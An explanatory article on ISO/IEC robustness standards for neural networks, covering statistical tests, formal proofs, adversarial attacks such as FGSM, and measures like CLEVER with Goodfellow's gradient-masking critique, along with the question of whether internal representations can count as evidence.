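# Robustness Standards for Neural Networks and Evidence from Internal Representations

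## What robustness, internal representations and conformity assessment mean

In artificial intelligence, robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance when conditions change. The change may be fog in front of a camera, a typing error in a question to a chatbot, or a few pixels altered by an attacker. Engineers call any such specified change a perturbation. Standards bodies publish documents on how to assess robustness, and laws, contracts and certification schemes can refer to them. The most familiar evidence is a record of the system's outputs with and without the perturbation. A neural network also produces many numbers on the way to each output, and researchers have found ways to measure them. Whether those measurements should count as evidence of robustness is unsettled.

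### From input to output

A neural network consists of simple units and the weighted links between them. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its incoming links, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units usually stand in layers, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so a whole layer computes

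a = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the biases, f the non-linear function and a the resulting activations. The last layer's values are the output. Training adjusts the weights, in nearly all current systems by gradient descent, an algorithm that shifts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error on example data.

A network's internal representation of an input is the pattern of activations between its first and last layers. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a small network that computes the absolute value of a number x. One unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, a second unit does the same for −x, and the next layer adds the two. For an input of 3 the activations are 3 and 0, and for −3 they are 0 and 3, so the output is 3 both times.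 Other weights can produce the same outputs, at least over a limited range. Lehman and Stanley also trained ordinary networks on samples of this function between −1 and 1. They report that most such networks fit the samples but do not systematically extend the function beyond that interval.

### Robustness in ISO/IEC 25059

A joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes AI standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 25059, is a quality model, a structured list of properties that developers and buyers can use to specify what an AI system must do. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain "its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2023), including unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference and environmental conditions. Functional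 correctness is the degree to which the system gives correct results with the needed precision.

This model treats robustness as part of reliability. The draft second edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, lists it there alongside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and repeats the 2023 definition of robustness word for word. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is processing the draft in parallel with ISO, and the ballot on it closed in March 2026.

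A claim of robustness is therefore about a system's results, specifically how well they hold up rather than how good they are. If one classifier scores 70% in clear weather and 69% in fog, while another drops from 95% to 80%, the second scores higher in both conditions but is less robust to fog. Nobody can test a system under "any circumstances", so the first step in ISO/IEC (2025), a draft on statistical methods of assessment, is to specify the perturbations the system is meant to withstand.

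ISO/IEC 25059 mentions a system's internal workings under transparency, which concerns how much appropriate information about the system reaches the people who need it. ISO/IEC describes a system with low transparency as one whose internal workings are difficult to inspect from outside, and warns that missing processing records can make it harder to test. The robustness clause doesn't mention activations or representations, though it lists "attributes related to the proper operation of the system" among the circumstances, a phrase vague enough that it could be read to include internals. The word "internal" can also mislead, because in this family of software standards an "internal" quality measure traditionally concerns static attributes of the product, such as its source code, not activations.

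### Three senses of "looking inside"

An analyst with access to a network's weights can use them to prove facts about its outputs. In the absolute-value network, for example, if the input lies between 1 and 2, the unit for positive numbers has an activation between 1 and 2 and the other unit has an activation of 0, so the output also lies between 1 and 2. Sampling could not guarantee this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. The technical report TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) classes proofs about a network's behaviour as formal methods. The calculation above is a white-box method, meaning one that needs the network's weights, gradients or activations, but it yields output-based evidence because its conclusion concerns only outputs.

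Measuring activations is different because the measurement itself is the finding. In one experiment, Lehman and Stanley computed the squared difference between each hidden unit's activation for x and its activation for −x, and penalised the network during training for large differences. This number measures how symmetrical the representation is, whatever the network outputs. It can mislead, though. In the hand-built network, the first two units would score badly (3 and 0 against 0 and 3) even though the whole design is perfectly symmetrical, because the symmetry appears only one layer later, after the addition.

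Interpreting an activation means saying what it represents. For example, a unit might respond to the mouth in a picture of a face, or a pattern of activations might encode the language of a sentence. Evidence for an interpretation can come from correlation, when the activation rises whenever the feature is present, or from intervention, when changing the activation changes the feature in the output. Researchers often use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

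Measurements and interpretations of activations are representation-level evidence because they describe the network's internal representations. A proof about outputs is not representation-level evidence, even if the proof required analyzing the network's internal layers.

### Matching pictures from different internals

The distinction matters because a network's outputs can leave out things worth knowing about it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small image generators, each of which draws a single picture. The network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, and running it on every pixel produces the image.

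Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of such networks. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors picked the images they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks behind them. This process produced pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Training took 100,000 steps, each over every pixel of a 256 by 256 image. The two networks' skull images look identical. These networks take only a pixel's position as input, so the comparison covers practically everything they can do, which no test of a language model could achieve.

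The same simplicity makes the internals easy to inspect, because one can plot a unit's activation at every pixel as an image. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained skull network, the plots are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect each other. The ideal opposite, which the evolved networks approach, is a unified factored representation.

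They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing single weights in the evolved skull network widened the mouth or made an eye wink while leaving the rest of the face intact, and changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top. Varying weights in the gradient-trained networks distorted the skull, frequently broke the butterfly's symmetry, and often changed the apple's stem, body and colour together.

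Kumar and colleagues say they picked sweeps that showed each kind of network at its best, and they published the complete set, so readers can check whether the examples were selective. They also tested whether the gradient-trained network could have order that is spread over combinations of units and so doesn't show in any single unit. The disorder remained when they re-plotted the activations along their main axes of variation and when they moved the weights in random directions.

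None of this makes the disordered, gradient-trained skull network less robust in the ISO/IEC sense. Varying a weight changes the network itself, and if its weights stay fixed, the network draws the right skull every time. A hardware fault that corrupted stored weights would be an exception, since the 2021 ISO/IEC definition is worded to avoid excluding hardware failure. The pairs do show that even a network's complete set of outputs does not determine its internal representation.

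That hidden difference can matter when someone trains the network further, as providers do when they update a model. Lehman and Stanley retrained the networks for the same three pictures on only part of each image. In each of 30 rounds, they trained towards a variation, such as an open mouth, and then back to the original. They then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. On four tasks, the evolved networks were damaged less than the gradient-trained ones. On a fifth, where the variation was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks degraded badly, so an orderly representation helped only when the new material fit its existing order. The best evidence that the representation itself was responsible comes from a butterfly network trained by gradient descent with an added penalty for asymmetrical activations. It forgot 47% less than the version without the penalty.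 A penalty that imposed the wrong symmetry made forgetting worse.

Gradient descent can produce partly orderly internals. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, obtained them by removing units that duplicated one another, in one case cutting a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The effect peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell off quickly on either side. Their score is the share of weights that can be disturbed while a vision-language model still recognises the picture, and they defend it only for comparing networks with one another. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more regular internals by training with a second network that rewards regular activations. They too found two networks that drew nearly identical butterflies but had different internals. They also observe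 that research on network internals mostly describes representations and seldom evaluates them, but a certifier would need them evaluated.

Lehman and Stanley co-authored three of these four papers, and all four rely on the same family of small picture-drawing networks. The case is much weaker for large language models. Kumar and colleagues argue partly by analogy and partly from odd behaviour. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but chickens, ducks and geese wrongly. GPT-4 no longer made this error, but they concede that we cannot tell whether a model's internals have improved just because such an error has disappeared.

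### Who assesses, and against what

Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The provider can carry it out and declare the result (first-party assessment), a customer can do it before buying (second-party), or an independent body can do it and issue a certificate (third-party). The choice greatly affects access to internal evidence. The provider holds the weights, a customer who reaches the model over the internet usually sees only outputs, and an independent body sees whatever law or contract obliges the provider to show.

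Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate attests that a particular product met particular requirements, while a management-system certificate attests that an organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities, records and reviews in place. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is of the second kind. In the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, CEN distinguishes trustworthiness as an ongoing organisational process, for which it cites ISO/IEC 42001, from trustworthiness as a set of properties of a system. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may well ask whether a company plans its tests and acts on the results, but the certificate does not show how any one model performs in a given condition, such as fog.

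European officials are concerned about the same gap. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, and calls for standards centred on systems and products.

The documents differ in how binding they are. A technical report provides information but no requirements; the scope of TR 24029-1, for example, is to provide "background about existing methods". A technical specification can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC publish one when a field is still developing or when there is not enough agreement for a full standard. An international standard has passed a vote of national standards bodies. Anyone claiming conformity with it must meet the requirements worded with "shall", but using the standard is voluntary unless a contract or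 law requires it. The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) contains many such requirements, for instance that thresholds "shall be defined", but they are not binding before publication. Not every international standard sets a pass mark. ISO/IEC 25059, for example, supplies terms and categories but no threshold for robustness.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another route but must then demonstrate conformity without that presumption. European adoption alone does not create the presumption, so the 2024 European edition of ISO/IEC 25059 does not confer it by itself. JRC adds that documents containing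 only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption. A measure of internal representations that appears only in a technical report would therefore not support it, however sound the science, until a standard made the measure a requirement that an assessor can check.

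## Tests and proofs about outputs in ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. It consists of a 2021 overview, a 2023 standard on mathematical proof, and a December 2025 draft on statistical testing. Several of the methods need access to a network's weights, but nearly all produce a statement about its outputs.

### An overview, a standard and a draft

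Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page technical report. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023. The table of contents of their edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), lists three families of methods. Statistical methods compute performance measures, such as accuracy, on test data and compare them across conditions. Formal methods prove that a property holds. Empirical methods consist of field trials, benchmarking and "a posteriori testing", which means judging outputs after the system produces them.

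The general definition of robustness also covers external interference and harsh environments. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that Part 1 applies the definition mainly to changes in the input data. Most research and the two later parts do the same.

Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard and deals only with formal methods.

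Part 3, on statistical methods, is unfinished. According to the project page of DIN, the German standards institute, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, work began in August 2023. ISO/IEC registered the draft on 2 December 2025, and the text is dated 8 December. The British version for public comment, BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), is identical. The Serbian standards institute, which tracks ISO/IEC projects, records that voting closed on 28 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the document as under development at that stage, and no final draft or published edition had appeared. Under ISO's stage codes, the committee can now approve the draft as a final draft, hold a second ballot, send it back or drop it.

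Everything below about Part 3 rests on the December 2025 draft, and the wording could well change before publication. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of Part 2, advised that a fair comparison of two networks needs the same task, domain and objective. The published version of Part 2 made these conditions requirements.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

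An assessor first needs to know which inputs the system is meant to handle. ISO calls this set of inputs the domain and requires developers to describe it by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible.

Perturbations can fall inside the domain or outside it. ISO/IEC illustrate this in the draft with a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. A cheap microphone or a voice in the background is an unusual condition within the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers doesn't imply that it should work for them, but it shows users what happens if they try. A change in the proportions of speakers also counts as a perturbation. If the developer expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men, average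 performance can shift even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

Both Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 then name four properties that an assessor can examine.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. It suits tasks with a definite answer, such as classification. A photograph of a car should still get the label "car" with a little random noise added, and an assessor can increase the noise step by step until the label changes.

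Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. A network that estimates house prices should respond to an extra square metre, but only slightly. The draft of Part 3 tests sensitivity by checking whether outputs, or the model's confidence in them, stay within a chosen range. According to a note in the published Part 2, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs" when a change in the input is informative, which contradicts the definition above it. The 2022 draft instead described sensitivity as responding to informative change, so the published note looks like an editing error.

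Relevance concerns which parts of an input influence the output most. If a classifier labels a photograph "ship", an analyst can estimate how much each pixel contributed and display the results as a map. A map that highlights the water and not the hull would suggest that the network will fail on a ship in dry dock. ISO/IEC warn that each analysis is valid for only one input and that explanations can differ widely between inputs, so the results are hard to generalise across a domain with many dimensions. A person also has to decide whether each map looks acceptable. In the draft, ISO/IEC describe this judgement as subjective and caution that generalising from it amplifies the bias of the person judging. The draft contains no threshold for relevance.

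Relevance describes the link between a network's inputs and outputs. A map of influential pixels, for example, doesn't show how the network encodes a ship. Relevance can still look like evidence about internals because many techniques for computing it use the network's gradients.

Reachability is whether a system controlled by a neural network can enter a given set of states, for example whether a robot arm can move into the space where a person stands. Each output changes the next input, so the assessor tests sequences rather than separate inputs. A controller with three possible actions has about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 steps, and a sample can easily miss the few that end badly. The draft therefore recommends statistical testing of reachability only when the output space has few dimensions and the assessor tests enough sequences to cover it.

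### Robust around one input, or everywhere

Most robustness claims are local, meaning that they concern the neighbourhood of one particular input. For a classifier f and an input x₀, the usual formula is

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest change considered. If the inputs are images and ε is two brightness levels, the formula covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than two levels. For a network that outputs a number, the requirement becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. The neighbourhood doesn't have to be a distance. The example that ISO give in Part 2 is a correctly classified picture of a car, with the requirement that every rotation of it by up to 5 degrees also gets the label "car".

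A local robustness result holds only for the image it was proved for. Proving robustness for 1,000 test images does not guarantee it for the next image the camera takes.

Global robustness means that a property holds for every possible input in the domain. The local formula can't simply be extended to all inputs, because a classifier with more than one label has to switch between them somewhere, and nearly identical inputs on either side of that boundary get different labels. A global property therefore needs a different rule for which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. This is feasible in ISO's example of air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed. An engineer could require that the system never orders a sharp turn when the other aircraft is distant and moving away. Such rules are hard to write for images, because a single pixel has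 no meaning on its own. People usually verify local properties because they are easier to specify.

### Measuring a drop in performance

The simplest test in the draft of Part 3 is to measure how much performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. ISO/IEC consider this test especially useful for conditions outside the intended domain. The developer must set a limit on the drop in advance, and the system counts as robust "along that property" if the measured drop is below that limit.

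The two sets of test data can differ in size and source, but the main difference between them has to be the condition under study. If the clear images came from one city and the foggy images from another, the drop in performance would reflect both the fog and the unfamiliar streets.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 470 of 500 clear images (94%) and 445 of 500 different, foggy images (89%). Accuracy drops by 5 percentage points, so the system passes if the allowed drop is 6.

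Another 1,000 images would have given a somewhat different drop, though. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.0176

or about 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The limit of 6 lies well inside it, which means that the data are compatible with a system that meets the requirement and with one that clearly fails it. If fog really cost this classifier 8 points, it would still pass a test of this size roughly one time in seven.

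The draft's rule compares the measured drop with the limit and ignores sampling error. A stricter assessor could require the whole confidence interval to be below the limit, which would take nearly 6,000 images in each set at the same accuracies. Using the same 500 scenes with and without fog would narrow the interval, because differences between scenes would no longer add noise. But even in the most favourable case, where fog makes 25 correct answers wrong and corrects none, the interval would run from 3.1 to 6.9 points and still include the limit.

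### Testing one perturbation at a time

When engineers understand a perturbation well enough to generate it, they can test the system's response to it directly. They apply the perturbation to many inputs, check each output against a rule, and report the percentage of outputs that break the rule. The system passes if this percentage is below a limit set beforehand.

The draft's examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. One stability test swaps neighbouring characters at random to imitate typing errors and records whether the output changes. Another adds irrelevant text, a random web address, to the end of a social media post. A sensitivity test for software that rates the mood of a text appends a positive phrase. The software's confidence that the text is positive should then rise, or at least not fall by more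 than a set amount.

These tests compare a system's outputs with each other, so the data doesn't need to be labeled with correct answers and large samples are easy to test. If typing errors changed the output for 37 of 1,000 sentences, the failure rate would be 3.7%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 4.9%. An assessor could then conclude with some confidence that the system meets a 5% limit.

A test that doesn't use correct answers can't show whether the outputs were right to begin with. A program that rated every text "positive" would pass with no failures, because a typing error would never change its answer. A report of the failure rate should therefore also include the program's ordinary accuracy.

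Real conditions also occur together, such as fog at dusk with a dirty lens. The draft requires developers to test each perturbation separately whenever possible and then to test "meaningful combinations". Ten perturbations make 45 pairs, and the draft lets the developer decide which are meaningful.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test set. A third kind of test estimates the probability that an input drawn at random from a neighbourhood will violate the property. The developer sets a critical probability, such as one in a million, and the system passes if the estimate is lower.

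Plain sampling is a slow way to show this. If a tester draws n inputs and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, so ruling out one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs for a single neighbourhood. ISO/IEC cite two faster approaches. One borrows simulation techniques for rare events from reliability engineering and treats the question as a statistical hypothesis test. The other, multi-level splitting, approaches the failure in stages. The tester first samples widely and keeps the tenth of the inputs that come closest to failing, for example those where the correct label beats the runner-up by the smallest margin. The tester then generates new inputs at least as close to failure as these, keeps the worst tenth again, and repeats. If failure begins after six such stages, the estimated probability is

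0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

and the whole procedure needs thousands of runs instead of millions.

The result is still an estimate, and the draft describes such methods as "not sound", meaning that they can't guarantee that there are no failures. The estimate also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. A failure probability of one in a billion may be reassuring when the concern is random sensor noise, but it is little reassurance against an attacker who deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures.

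For attacks, the draft proposes measuring the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when the perturbation has a fixed maximum size. One of the techniques it lists for making the perturbations is the fast gradient sign method, which computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the network's error on the input x, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease that error. The attack shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. This is a white-box method, but the tester records only whether the label was wrong.

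The same draft covers measures based on separability, curvature, entropy and dropout, some of which come closer to a network's interior.

### Who sets the limit

The draft sets no pass threshold for any of these tests. Developers are to base each threshold on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, fix it before the assessment, and justify it in writing. Two companies could test the same network on the same images, measure the same drop of 5 points and reach opposite verdicts if one had set a limit of 6 points and the other a limit of 4. Anyone who relies on the verdict therefore needs to see the threshold and the reasons for it.

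Developers should define thresholds at the start of a project, but the timing rule lets them wait until the design stage and set them after a baseline evaluation. By then they know roughly how the network performs and could choose thresholds it will meet. The main safeguard is the written justification, which only works if someone independent reads it.

Once the system is in use, the developer has to keep collecting representative data and check it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, the developer must test it on the old data as well as the new. Running a network on a cheaper chip often means rounding its weights to fewer digits. This changes the network slightly, so the draft recommends checking that it still meets the earlier thresholds.

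### Proving a bound on a small network

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every input in a range. Part 2 of the standard describes three steps: write the system down as a mathematical model, state the requirement as a mathematical formula, and apply a formal method. The method returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)

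h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x = 1, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the output y is 1. Suppose y must change by no more than 0.3 when x changes by no more than 0.1.

Abstract interpretation passes a whole range of values through the network instead of a single number:

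- If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Everything in that range is positive, so h₁ also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- 1 − x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. ReLU removes the negative part, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1.
- The smallest possible y is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the largest is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The output therefore stays between 0.7 and 1.2 for every x in the range, and the requirement holds.

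As with the absolute-value network, the certificate concerns only the output, although the calculation put bounds on the hidden activations. A second network shows what that leaves open:

g₁ = ReLU(3x − 2)

g₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = g₁ − g₂

For every x between 0.9 and 1.1, this network gives exactly the same output as the first, but its activations are different. At x = 0.95, for example, the first network has activations of 0.9 and 0.05, the second has 0.85 and 0, and both output 0.85. A certificate that y stays between 0.7 and 1.2 holds for both networks, so an assessor can't use it to determine which one is inside the product.

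The network's internals affect how hard the proof is. Passing ranges through the second network gives 0.7 to 1.3 for g₁ and 0 to 0.1 for g₂, and so 0.6 to 1.3 for y. These bounds are correct but too wide, because abstract interpretation combines the smallest g₁, which occurs at x = 0.9, with the largest g₂, which occurs at x = 1.1, although x can't have both values at once. If the requirement were that y never fall below 0.65, the method would reach no conclusion, even though the network meets the requirement.

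A solver can determine whether the requirement holds by searching for a violation, here an x between 0.9 and 1.1 with y below 0.65. It treats each unit's possible states as separate cases. If x is at most 1, g₂ is zero and y = 3x − 2, which is at least 0.7. If x is above 1, y = 2x − 1, which is more than 1. Neither case allows a violation, which proves that the requirement holds. If the requirement had been that y never fall below 0.8, the solver would have found a counterexample at x = 0.9, where y is 0.7.

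Wang and colleagues describe formal verification as giving lower bounds on adversarial robustness and adversarial testing as giving upper bounds. For example, if a proof rules out any change of label for perturbations up to two brightness levels, and an attack succeeds at five, then the smallest perturbation that changes the label is larger than two levels and no larger than five.

### The cost of proof, and two clauses on design

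The solver had to consider two cases because one unit could be either zero or positive within the range. Each additional such unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Practical tools avoid most of this work by ruling out many cases together, or by calculating ranges first and splitting only where the bounds are too wide, but the difficulty still grows with the size of the network.

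ISO acknowledges in the introduction to Part 2 that formal methods "can have issues in terms of scalability", but says they apply to all types of neural network. The introduction doesn't specify the network size at which these issues arise, and the number of weights would be only part of the answer. A very large network can be easy to verify over a tiny input range, where almost every unit stays on one side of zero, while a much smaller network can be intractable over a wide range. A claim that a tool can handle networks of a certain size therefore also needs to include the perturbation and the property that the tool proved.

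Two headings in Part 2, "Identifying the recognized features" and "Checking separability", sound closer to the subject of internal representations. The first suggests finding out which input features the network responds to, and the second suggests checking how well it keeps classes apart. Neither heading implies measuring activations, since an engineer could do both from inputs and outputs, for example with a relevance analysis. The table of contents lists both under design and development. Under verification and validation, where a developer shows that the finished system meets its requirements, the headings are "Covering parts of the input domain" and "Measuring perturbation impact". The contents list therefore suggests that recognised features and separability help developers to build a network, while the evidence for accepting it concerns inputs and outputs.

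### Why language models fit badly

This framework is hard to apply to both the inputs and the outputs of large language models. ISO uses English sentences as its example of an unbounded input domain, because there are infinitely many of them. It suggests that a developer can describe such a domain by a bounded attribute, such as a maximum sentence length. The set is then finite but still too large to manage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 pieces, most of them meaningless, and people send models much longer texts.

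For text, a neighbourhood defined by the number of altered letters also mixes changes the system should ignore with changes it must act on. A slight change in brightness almost never changes what a photograph shows, but changing one letter can turn "do not open the valve" into "do now open the valve", and a model that treated the two sentences alike would be dangerous. Someone has to separate the two kinds of change, by hand or with another program.

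There is often no single correct output. A stability criterion in Part 2 requires knowing the expected output in advance, and ISO recommends it for decisions such as classification. If a user asks for a summary of a report and then repeats the request with a typing error, the two summaries will probably use different words. Both may be good, but a test that required identical output would still fail the model.

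Many models also generate answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives a materially different answer to 4% of questions when they are repeated exactly, and to 6% when the second version contains a typing error. The typing errors account for only about 2 percentage points of the 6%. The tester also needs a person or another model to judge which answers are materially different, and the judge's mistakes affect the result.

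Some of the framework still applies if the task is narrow enough. A developer can make a model answer multiple-choice questions or sort messages into fixed categories, then measure drops in performance and failure rates as before. A proof is also possible in principle. If each of the ten words in a message has five approved synonyms, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the message, and a verifier could show that the model puts them all in the same category. But that proof would cover only one message, one list of synonyms and one task, and people use general-purpose models for tasks that their developers never listed.

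The supporting standards for open-ended text are also unfinished. The performance-drop test needs a performance measure, and for language tasks the draft of Part 3 refers developers to ISO/IEC 23282 for suitable ones. ISO's project list already shows the vote on Part 3 as closed, but it still lists ISO/IEC 23282 as a committee draft. ISO/IEC 42119-8, a separate specification on the quality of prompt-based text systems, has only just entered preparation.

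## Internal measures in the draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029

Four measures in the December 2025 draft come closer to a network's internals than performance drops and failure rates do: separability, curvature, output entropy and Monte Carlo dropout. Most of them still concern data or outputs. The draft gives each measure only a paragraph or two and cites other papers for the method.

### Separability, and a mismatched citation

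Data are more separable the farther apart points from different classes lie. ISO/IEC link separability to robustness and say this kind of assessment aims to find a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. They cite two papers, but neither provides such a bound for an ordinary network.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked when a robust classifier can exist at all. They proved that it requires at least one class to be concentrated, meaning that all but a small fraction of its examples lie in a region with a volume of at most

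C · e^(−nε)

where n is the number of values in an input, ε is the size of perturbation to withstand (with the data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1), and C is the volume of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so for an ε of 0.01 the examples must fit into less than a ten-trillionth of C.

Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one does exist if each class also lies almost entirely outside the others' regions after those are widened by 2ε. The proof doesn't provide a general way to build the classifier. It also can't help an assessor choose between two networks trained on the same images, because concentration is a property of the images and is the same for both.

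The draft's example of a separability method is SMART, a framework that Yuanchun Xiong and Baowen Zhang published in 2022. ISO/IEC describe it as estimating a local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a network's output can change near a given input, by means of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. SMART doesn't do this. The assessor attacks the network, mixes the resulting adversarial images with clean ones, and labels the mixture twice, first with the correct labels and then with the network's predictions. For each labelling, the assessor compares the distances between points of the same class with the distances between points of different classes. The more these two sets of distances differ, the more separable the data. The score is

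1 / (1 + e^−(2 − M₁/M₀))

where M₀ is the separability under the correct labels and M₁ the separability under the predicted ones. The calculation uses only inputs and labels, so the evidence is output-based. Xiong and Zhang treat a higher score as better, but a network that labelled every image correctly would score 0.73, while one that assigned labels with no relation to the images would have an M₁ near zero and score about 0.88.

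The draft's description fits a different measure, CLEVER, which Xiong and Zhang used as a benchmark for SMART. The wording is almost identical to their one-sentence summary of CLEVER, so the drafters probably attached it to the wrong method. The draft's bibliography doesn't list CLEVER, and an assessor who followed the citation would compute a different measure from the one described.

Separability can also be measured inside a network, as *RDI* (2025) does with the vectors in a feature layer. Such a measurement would count as representation-level evidence.

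### A lower bound from sampled gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER for classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the highest. Suppose a network scores a photograph 5 for "car" and 3 for "truck", a gap of 2. If the gap can shrink by at most 4 for every unit of distance that the image moves, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can turn the car into a truck. With several rival classes, the bound is the smallest such ratio:

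β = min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)] / L_j

Here x₀ is the original input, c is the class the network assigns to it, and f_c and f_j are the scores for c and a rival class j. L_j is the local Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j, which is the steepest slope of that difference within a radius R of x₀. No perturbation smaller than both β and R can change the label.

If L_j is exact, this is a proof. For a large network nobody can calculate it exactly, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 1,024 random points around the image, compute the slope of the gap at each, and keep the steepest. They repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradient calculations for one image and one rival class. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. They fit it to the 500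 maxima and use its upper end as their estimate of L_j.

CLEVER is a white-box method because it needs gradients, but it yields output-based evidence, since the result concerns only whether the label changes.

A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that changed the label. Weng and colleagues checked their estimates against a strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On the image classifiers MobileNet and ResNet-50, the estimate was too high for at most 4% of images. On Inception-v3 it was too high for up to 25%, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted, although Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. For one handwritten-digit classifier, even the average estimate was too high. It was 3.31 when the attack targeted the least likely label, but the attack succeeded with an average perturbation of 2.35.

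### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how the estimate can fail completely. If a fragile network first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, it works as before and is just as easy to fool, because ordinary digital images already have about that precision. But a rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the slope is zero at nearly every randomly chosen point. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and rates it as extremely robust.

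CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The ramps meet this condition, but if they are narrow enough, a finite sample will almost certainly miss them all. The same failure can happen by accident when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. A user therefore can't tell from a good CLEVER score whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

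*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that the score was intended for people who can see how the network processes its input. Such a person can round the input as usual but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. The paper tests this on 100 images with DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image classifier. For random target labels, reducing the colours to 3 bits or compressing the images as JPEGs did not inflate the average score, which was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with reduced colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

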